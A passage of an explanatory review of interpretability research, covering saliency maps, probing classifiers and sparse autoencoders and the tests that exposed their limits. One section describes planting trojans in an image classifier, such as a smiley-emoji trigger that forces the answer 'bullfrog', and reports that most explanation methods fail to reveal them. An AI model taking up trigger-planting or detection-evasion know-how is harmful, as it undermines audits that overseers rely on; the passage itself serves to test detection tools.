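# How interpretability methods gain and lose favour: saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders under downstream tests

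## What interpretability research is and how its methods are judged

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field. The finished network therefore comes with no description of how it works.

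Interpretability researchers have changed their favoured method several times since 2013. Image researchers drew saliency maps, pictures of how much each part of an input matters to the output. Language researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a property of the input off a network's internal numbers. Later groups studied single neurons and the circuits that connect them, and from 2023 many turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), second networks that rewrite those internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each of these approaches became a research agenda, which a group of researchers pursues for years with shared assumptions about why it will succeed. All of them drew criticism, and some lost much of their following.

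### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the results and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation, and each position in the list is called a neuron.

Take a toy network that sorts film reviews. Its input is two counts, *p* words of praise and *c* words of complaint, and its middle layer has two neurons:

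A = 2*p* + *c*
B = *p* + 2*c*

The last layer outputs A − B, and a positive number means a favourable review. A review with three words of praise and one complaint gives the activation (7, 5) and the output 2. A review with two words of praise and four complaints gives (8, 10) and the output −2. Neuron A alone is a poor guide to tone because it is higher for the unfavourable review, so tone has to be read from the difference between the neurons. The activation is a point in a plane, and (1, −1) is a direction in that plane. Multiplying (7, 5) and (1, −1) position by position and adding the results gives 7 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = 2, which measures how far the point lies along the direction, up to a constant factor.

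A feature is a property that a network represents, and researchers often take features to be directions of this sort. Real models have thousands of neurons in a layer and may store more features than neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition. A large language model has billions of weights and no short summary like the toy network's three lines of arithmetic.

### What "mechanistic" adds

Suppose someone rebuilds the toy network so that its last layer ignores neuron B and outputs only A. The activations of both neurons stay the same, so a probe would still recover the tone of every review from A − B, but the network would no longer use that difference. To detect this, a researcher has to change B while holding A fixed and check whether the output changes.

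Barez and colleagues' definition of mechanistic interpretability requires a study to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims with interventions, such as switching a component off or adding a direction to the activations (steering). By that standard, a probe is only descriptive, but it becomes part of a mechanistic study when someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour.

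In everyday use, "mechanistic" has a looser meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four senses of the word: the strict causal one, any inspection of a model's internals, the output of one particular community, and the whole of interpretability. They trace the confusion to the field's history. Chris Olah, who led early work on circuits, coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. Saliency maps belonged to computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time, while language researchers had developed probing separately. When the circuits researchers moved to language models in 2021, the language researchers already had probes, studies of single neurons and some causal tests, and they complained that the newcomers were reinventing these methods. Many of the newcomers were motivated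 by concern that AI might threaten human survival, but few of the language researchers had entered the field for that reason.

### The missing answer key

The central difficulty in judging any interpretability method is that nobody has a list of what a network actually computes to check the method's results against. Checking a classifier is easier, because a person can look at the photograph and see whether the label is right.

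*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the truth about the data (which factors are responsible for the correct label) from the truth about the model (which factors influence its prediction). In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) retells a medical case in which the two diverge. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" is accurate about the model, but a doctor who graded explanations by medical sense would mark it wrong.

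Researchers can inspect every weight in a model, but they have no agreed way to translate those weights into human terms. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoids this problem by using models built to follow a known decision tree, so an investigator's predictions are either right or wrong. However, a method that succeeds on these purpose-built models may fail on models trained in the ordinary way.

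### Four kinds of evidence

For most models, researchers use substitutes for an answer key. The most basic is plausibility, which means that the explanation makes sense to a person. When Google researchers altered images to activate chosen units of an image classifier, dog faces appeared all over the pictures, which seemed reasonable for a network trained on many animal photographs. Barez and colleagues write that the field still often validates its methods this way. But people accept a plausible explanation whether or not it is true of the model. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second, trained to imitate human players' explanations, explained those moves in words. The second model's explanations would sound right whatever had caused the moves.

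An internal metric scores a method against the method's own aims. For SAEs, this is usually reconstruction error, the gap between the original activation and the SAE's rewritten version. Such scores are easy to compute and let engineers compare versions of a method, but it is much less clear that a better score means a better understanding. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent the first half of 2024 working with such scores, and in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much from that work.

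Sanity checks are tests that a method must pass for its explanations to be informative about the model. For example, an explanation should change when a researcher replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. If it stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. Passing this check doesn't prove that a method works, since an explanation may change with the weights and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied sanity checks to the metrics that researchers use to grade written descriptions of neurons. Many common metrics gave the same scores after massive changes to the concept labels used in the grading.

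The remaining kind of evidence is comparison with baselines on downstream tasks. A downstream task is one that a person can state without mentioning interpretability, and a baseline is the simpler or less resource-intensive method that a new method must beat. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts (were "out of distribution"), and found that plain linear probes did better. Without that comparison, a respectable score for the SAEs would have looked like a success. *Pando* guards against the related mistake of crediting an interpretability tool for a correct answer when the investigator could have got the same information by asking the model.

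Downstream evidence is the hardest of the four to dismiss, but it is narrow. In the film-review network, a person who knows all three formulas classifies tone no better than a person who has fitted a line to some labelled reviews and understands nothing about the network. So a method can do best on a downstream task without explaining anything, and a true explanation may give no advantage. Barez and colleagues grade explanations on five criteria, which the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* lists as accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and ease of understanding. They separately discuss whether other methods could do the same safety job just as well.

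### Real users, simplified tasks and proxies

The best-known attempt to organise the ways interpretability methods are evaluated predates SAEs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised evaluation for relying on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are meant for doctors, the experimenter measures whether they help doctors make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the results compared with a demanding baseline, namely how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. An experimenter might show them an explanation and an input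 and ask them to predict the model's output, or ask what would have to change for the output to be different.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and instead measures a formal property, such as how few inputs a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or property in question, a condition that is easy to forget. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that most studies scored SAEs on proxies such as reconstruction error, and relatively few rigorously compared their usefulness with standard baselines.

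*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that tests with real users stayed rare in research on language models because they are slow and specific to one application. The survey also uses "functionally grounded" in a different sense, to mean that an explanation accurately reflects the model. Later papers may use the term in either sense.

The downstream tests of 2024 and 2025 don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Detecting harmful prompts is close to a real application, but a computer scores the detector against labels and no user takes part. This makes the tests easy to run and repeat, but it leaves out human understanding, which was central to Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as the ability to explain something in understandable terms to a human.

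### One word for several aims

The year before, Lipton had objected that researchers called their models interpretable but meant different things by the word. Some wanted reasons to trust a model. Others wanted hypotheses about cause and effect in the world, or to know whether a model would work in unfamiliar conditions. Still others wanted information that would help people make decisions, or a way to check that decisions were fair.

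Lipton separated transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which means extracting useful information from a trained model. If a model shows a doctor which earlier cases a tumour resembles, the doctor learns something useful but not how the model classified the tumour. A deep decision tree is only partly transparent, because each branch makes sense but the whole tree is too large for anyone to hold in mind. A method that serves one aim therefore need not be faulted for failing at another. Lipton still wanted researchers to define interpretability whenever they claimed it, and to state the objective of each post-hoc method and give evidence that the method meets it.

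Both papers also argue that people want interpretability because ordinary scores leave things out. Lipton says the demand arises when performance on a test set fails to capture the real consequences of using a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim attribute it to "incompleteness" in how a problem has been formalised. In safety, for example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. This makes downstream benchmarks an awkward test of interpretability, because a benchmark is itself a score and covers only the part of the problem that somebody has already formalised. Both papers still call for more testing of interpretability.

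### How to tell that an agenda has lost favour

Researchers deprioritise methods more often than they declare them worthless. They move people and effort elsewhere without reaching a final verdict. Outsiders can use four signs to judge whether a method has lost favour, but for SAEs the signs conflict.

The clearest sign that a method has gained or lost favour is a statement by the researchers concerned. Smith and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment", and later that year the same team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Such statements come with dates and reasons, but each covers only one team, and a group that gradually stops using a method may never publish one.

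The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly catalogue of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on sparse coding, the agenda to which SAEs belong, and lists 44 papers. For pragmatic interpretability, the approach that DeepMind's team had moved to, it estimates 30 to 60 researchers and lists 3 papers. Sparse coding was therefore still among the larger agendas in safety research in the year that DeepMind's leading team stepped back from it. These estimates are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the previous edition, spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information. Anthropic has also advertised for people to reverse-engineer trained models, a goal that DeepMind's team had set aside, but the advertisement, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, is undated and gives no headcount.

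Publication counts are less exact than they look. Papers appear months after the work, so a count can keep rising after researchers have moved on. Counts also depend on what "interpretability" covers. Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the five years before 2017, when the term covered rule lists and decision trees as well as neural networks. Papers have also become easier to produce. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's programme chairs, reports that submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Over the same two years, the share with a single author rose from about 9% to 24%, and those papers tended to contain more AI-written text than the rest. The chairs think AI tools probably account for a significant part of the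 growth, but do not estimate how much.

Practical use can conflict with all of these. In October 2025, seven months after DeepMind's announcement, the interpretability company Goodfire described deploying SAE-based probes in production at the internet company Rakuten to detect personal information. A firm that wants a working detector can use the method without sharing the hopes that once drew researchers to it. Safety researchers and academics may also diverge because their aims differ. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of the funding, while others continued out of scientific curiosity.

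## Saliency maps and the tests they failed, 2013–2023

Saliency maps failed several careful tests between 2018 and 2023, yet people kept using them in medicine and publishing new versions. The method began as a way to estimate how much an image classifier's score would change if one pixel changed slightly.

### From the gradient to integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned that question into a picture. Write S(I) for the score that a network gives an image I for one class, such as "dog". If S were linear, so that S(I) = w·I + b, the weights w would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

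S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here w is the gradient, which contains a slope for each pixel. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each slope, so a pixel is bright if a small change to it would move the score a lot, up or down. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, so the map takes very little compute.

Simonyan and colleagues put the original map to a downstream use in 2013, when they entered it in a contest to locate objects in photographs. It had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning method had an error rate of 29.9%, but unlike the saliency method, it had learned from marked object locations. However, locating an object is a different task from finding what the network relied on, since a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf under it.

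Other researchers soon proposed variants. Guided Backprop discards negative signals on the way back through the network and produces sharper maps. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer and produces a coarse heat map. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that the plain gradient can miss a feature that plainly matters. Their example is a network with one input:

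f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. So f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and x gets no credit.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. For an image, x′ is usually solid black. (The attribution literature calls x′ the "baseline", which has nothing to do with the rival methods in a benchmark.) The credit for feature i is

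IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x′ = 0 and x = 2, so the line passes through the points 2α. The slope of f is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by x − x′ = 2 gives 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness.

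Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because every experiment they could think of left unclear whether a poor result came from the altered images, a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method. But axioms also left room for choice. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with reference input (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a rival method based on Shapley values from economics splits it equally. They conceded that preferring either answer seemed "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy the chosen axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and offers four new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

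### Scrambling the network

A saliency map of a bird photograph usually looks right because it outlines the bird, but an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, does the same without access to the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested which saliency methods did more than detect edges.

A saliency map that shows what a network has learned should change when the network's weights or training labels are randomised. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested both cases. The first test replaced the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, with random numbers one block at a time, from the output to the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each of the 17 steps. The second test shuffled the labels in a training set of small images, trained a network until it had memorised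 more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and when signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stays visible whatever the gradient is because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by x − x′, which is the image itself when the baseline x′ is black. A person looking at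 the map could easily miss that the network had been randomised.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images might explain the failures. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network may well respond to it, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. Similar maps from the two networks would then not be evidence against the method.

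Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the trained and untrained networks ought to respond to different parts of the image. In one task, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the object from one of two groups. After training, the Guided Backprop map highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while the map for an untrained network marked both. The plain gradient did the same. Both methods passed on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check was too weak to distinguish between the two methods.

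Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps from a few simple tasks, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop does not ignore the network's weights in every case. For an ordinary photograph of a single object, though, the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. They still accepted the principle behind the check, that nobody should debug a model with a method that doesn't depend on that model.

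### Deleting the pixels and retraining

If a saliency map marks the pixels a classifier relies on, deleting them should lower the classifier's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall simply because photographs with deleted pixels are unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect using the classifier ResNet-50, which scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

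Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains new networks on the damaged images. They ran it on three image collections with 18 ways of ranking pixels, and trained five networks for every setting. The lower the accuracy after retraining, the better the ranking. These are some of the ImageNet results with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
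| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, did not help. But squaring the maps before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance (VarGrad), greatly improved the results.

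Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR is weakened by testing a different network from the one the map explains. Photographs contain a lot of repeated information, as the 63.53% shows, so even if a map correctly marks the pixels the original network used, the new network could learn to use others.

The low scores are also open to doubt. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the retrained network can pick up clues from the positions of the missing pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on smaller images and found that Grad-CAM did well while integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did badly. The paper suggested that smooth maps might have an advantage, and its own method scored better when its map was smoothed.

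Song, Cha and Seo investigated this suspicion in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; revised version presented at a 2026 workshop). They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs without consulting any model. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, compared with 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Blurring a saliency map also improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although a blur that uses only the map can't add information about the network.

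Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. The shape of the removed regions may therefore explain some of the first two methods' large lead. It does little to explain the plain gradient's poor result, since randomly chosen pixels are also scattered and the gradient still did worse than random selection.

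### Planted shortcuts and trojans

Many people wanted to use saliency maps to catch models that had learned a shortcut. In a well-known demonstration, an explanation method revealed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether this works when nobody knows what the shortcut is. They imagined an engineer who has to find the fault in a model that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

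To create such models, they took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. A model counted as faulty if adding the same signal to a clean image pushed the prediction into that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, using a score for how similar two images look.

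When the tag was visible in the hand X-rays, the methods highlighted it for the faulty model, whose maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But they also partly highlighted it for the normal model, whose maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 even though that model ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background.

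An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may not have images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on clean hand X-rays and found a similarity of 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. By their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than the paper's conclusion suggests, though an engineer with only one model couldn't make this comparison.

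The experiment with people is more persuasive. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who weren't warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 when they saw no explanation. The maps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. A warning didn't change either median. The median fell to 2 only in the group that received both a warning and results from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

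*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) disputed the conclusion later that year. Its title is a direct answer to the earlier paper's, and it proposed a different score for comparing all kinds of explanation in the same situation.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network. A trojan is a hidden fault trained into a network so that a particular trigger causes a particular mistake. Four of the triggers were small patches. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph, for instance, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Another four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur, and the last four were everyday objects, such as a fork.

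For the saliency test, Casper and colleagues used only the patch triggers, because they knew exactly where each patch was. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing a patch, with two different networks, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. This setup favoured the methods, since a real investigator might not have a single image containing the trigger. Even so, most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector. Five, including the plain gradient, did somewhat better on average. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the score, beat it consistently. Occlusion covers the image in blocks, which may have suited it to finding a square patch, and Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

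They also tested nine methods that generate images to provoke the fault, and so don't need an image containing the trigger. These included feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Groups of 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even with the best methods people were right less than 50% of the time on average. None of the methods worked for the style trojans.

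Casper and colleagues caution that the twelve trojans in their benchmark can't represent every kind of fault. Planted triggers also tend to affect a network more strongly than natural faults do, so real debugging may be harder. That makes the poor results more worrying for anyone who hoped to debug models with saliency maps, but a method that fails to locate a patch could still be useful for something else.

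### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Experiments can always leave open the possibility that a better-designed method of the same kind would succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) partly ruled this out. Its theorems cover methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

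The one-input network from earlier is enough to show the problem. Compare three models at x = 2, with 0 as the reference input:

- f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at x = 2
- g(x) = x/2, which is rising at x = 2
- h(x), which climbs from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 1 at x = 2

All three models output 0 at the reference input and 1 at x = 2, so by completeness x gets a credit of 1 in every case. But a small increase in x would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. A user who sees only the credit can't tell which model it came from. The plain gradients at x = 2 are 0, ½ and −1, which correctly describe the effect of a small increase, although they don't give x's contribution to the change in output from the reference, which integrated gradients were designed to measure.

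Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for any number of features once the possible models are moderately varied, as neural networks are. If a user relies on the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature, their worst-case accuracy on rising models and their worst-case accuracy on falling models can't add up to more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves. So a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature increases the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect.

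The theorems concern guarantees across all the models a network might turn out to be, so a particular network may still behave well. All the methods succeed if the model is linear, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. Researchers can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues considered one version of the task, checking whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the pixels do, with no false alarms.

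The experiments tested the methods on real networks, ten trained on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some tabular datasets, such as credit applications. Every method was near chance on images, but those tests concerned single pixels, and people don't read saliency maps one pixel at a time.

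Correlated features cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that attributing credit to them individually can fail even for very simple functions, and proposed giving credit to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated group, so a ranking that is faithful to one of these models will be wrong for another. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the core of the proof.

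### Whether the tests caused the decline

Much of the criticism came from people who worked on explanation methods. Been Kim, a researcher at Google, co-wrote the 2018 sanity checks, the ROAR paper, the 2022 study of unknown shortcuts and the impossibility theorems, and had also helped create TCAV. The randomisation tests changed how researchers present new methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight-randomisation test as a routine step on its own new kind of saliency map. The map changed when the weights did, and the authors took this as a sign that it shows what the model really sees, which the test cannot establish.

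SHAP and integrated gradients stayed in use. Bilodeau and colleagues described both as widely used, citing applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. In the clinical-trial case, researchers had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that the theorems show to be unsafe in general. These examples don't show whether use was growing or shrinking.

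The shift away from saliency maps is clearer among safety researchers. Olah and the other circuits researchers had set their work apart from saliency maps by 2020 and moved to language models in 2021. The study of unknown shortcuts, the trojan benchmark and the impossibility theorems all came later, so they can't have started the shift. The sanity checks and ROAR came early enough to have contributed.

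The decline of saliency maps probably owed more to a change in what researchers wanted to know than to the arrival of language models. Attribution also works on text, and Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two text models in 2017. But a saliency map connects the input to the output and leaves out the steps in between, so even a perfect one would not have given circuits researchers what they were looking for.

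Attribution has since become part of mechanistic interpretability. Song and colleagues presented the 2026 version of their work at a workshop on the field and described attribution methods as building blocks for finding circuits and auditing models. If they are right, the bias they found in ROAR also matters to researchers who don't use saliency maps.

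## Probing classifiers and the doubts about what they show, 2016–2023

Unlike saliency maps, probes examine a network's intermediate layers, from which they can often recover a property of the input with high accuracy. But between 2019 and 2023, several research groups found that a successful probe proves much less about the model than people had assumed.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs a finished network on many inputs and records the activation h at one layer for each. Each activation gets a label, such as 1 for a favourable film review and 0 for an unfavourable one. The network's own weights stay fixed. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns the activation into a probability:

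P(label = 1) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. In the film-review network described earlier, a favourable review had the activation (7, 5) and an unfavourable one had (8, 10). A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives the first review a 0.88 probability of being favourable and the second 0.12. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on reviews it wasn't trained on.

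Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied linear probes to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They hoped to learn what each layer contributes and to diagnose faulty networks. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels got the class wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block they probed.

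A linear probe can do better on a later layer even though no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. The later layer can put the information in a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits and found that its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing.

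Language researchers had started similar work a year earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015 studies of word vectors, followed by studies of translation systems. Nobody had built grammar into the translation systems, and researchers wanted to know how much of it the systems had learned. Many took a probe's success to mean that the model represented the property being tested, and some took it as evidence of how the model did its task.

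### When the probe does the work

The film-review network shows one way this inference can fail. Both word counts can be calculated exactly from its two neurons, as *p* = (2A − B)/3 and *c* = (2B − A)/3. A flexible enough probe with enough examples could therefore learn to tell whether the number of praise words in a review is odd. Nothing in the network distinguishes odd from even, so the probe itself would have learned to make that distinction.

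Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as

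selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The extra layers added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless task. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Reducing the one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and left its accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, the usual precaution, switches off random units during training. It slightly lowered the selectivity of both larger probes.

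Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which the probe can use as a shortcut to its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejected the distinction behind the control task. It argued that learning a task and probing for it are equivalent in terms of information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. But the same argument implies that the activations of BERT, a Google language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. If that is what a probe measures, probing the activations has no advantage over probing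 the text. The more interesting question is how easily a probe can extract a property. Belinkov describes a measure of this by Voita and Titov, which penalises a probe for complexity as well as for errors.

A high score on the control task may reflect the activations as much as the probe. The random label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word contain everything needed to look it up. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

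Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard check in their 2026 survey, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Because an activation's position in the reasoning can reveal its label, the control probes were trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the paper's main experiments beat their controls.

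### When the model ignores the information

A highly selective probe may still find information that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained others on an equally large set of pairs with mixed tenses.

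In one type of model, a probe identified a sentence's tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising verbs, because the words that mattered for the label differed between its training and test sentences.

Much of the tense information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When the models started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% in both groups. To test whether a network would pick up a useless property without pretrained vectors, Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task of comparing the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the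 task.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the more direct approach of removing a property from BERT's activations and watching what happened to its predictions. If a probe finds the direction w, this formula removes it:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

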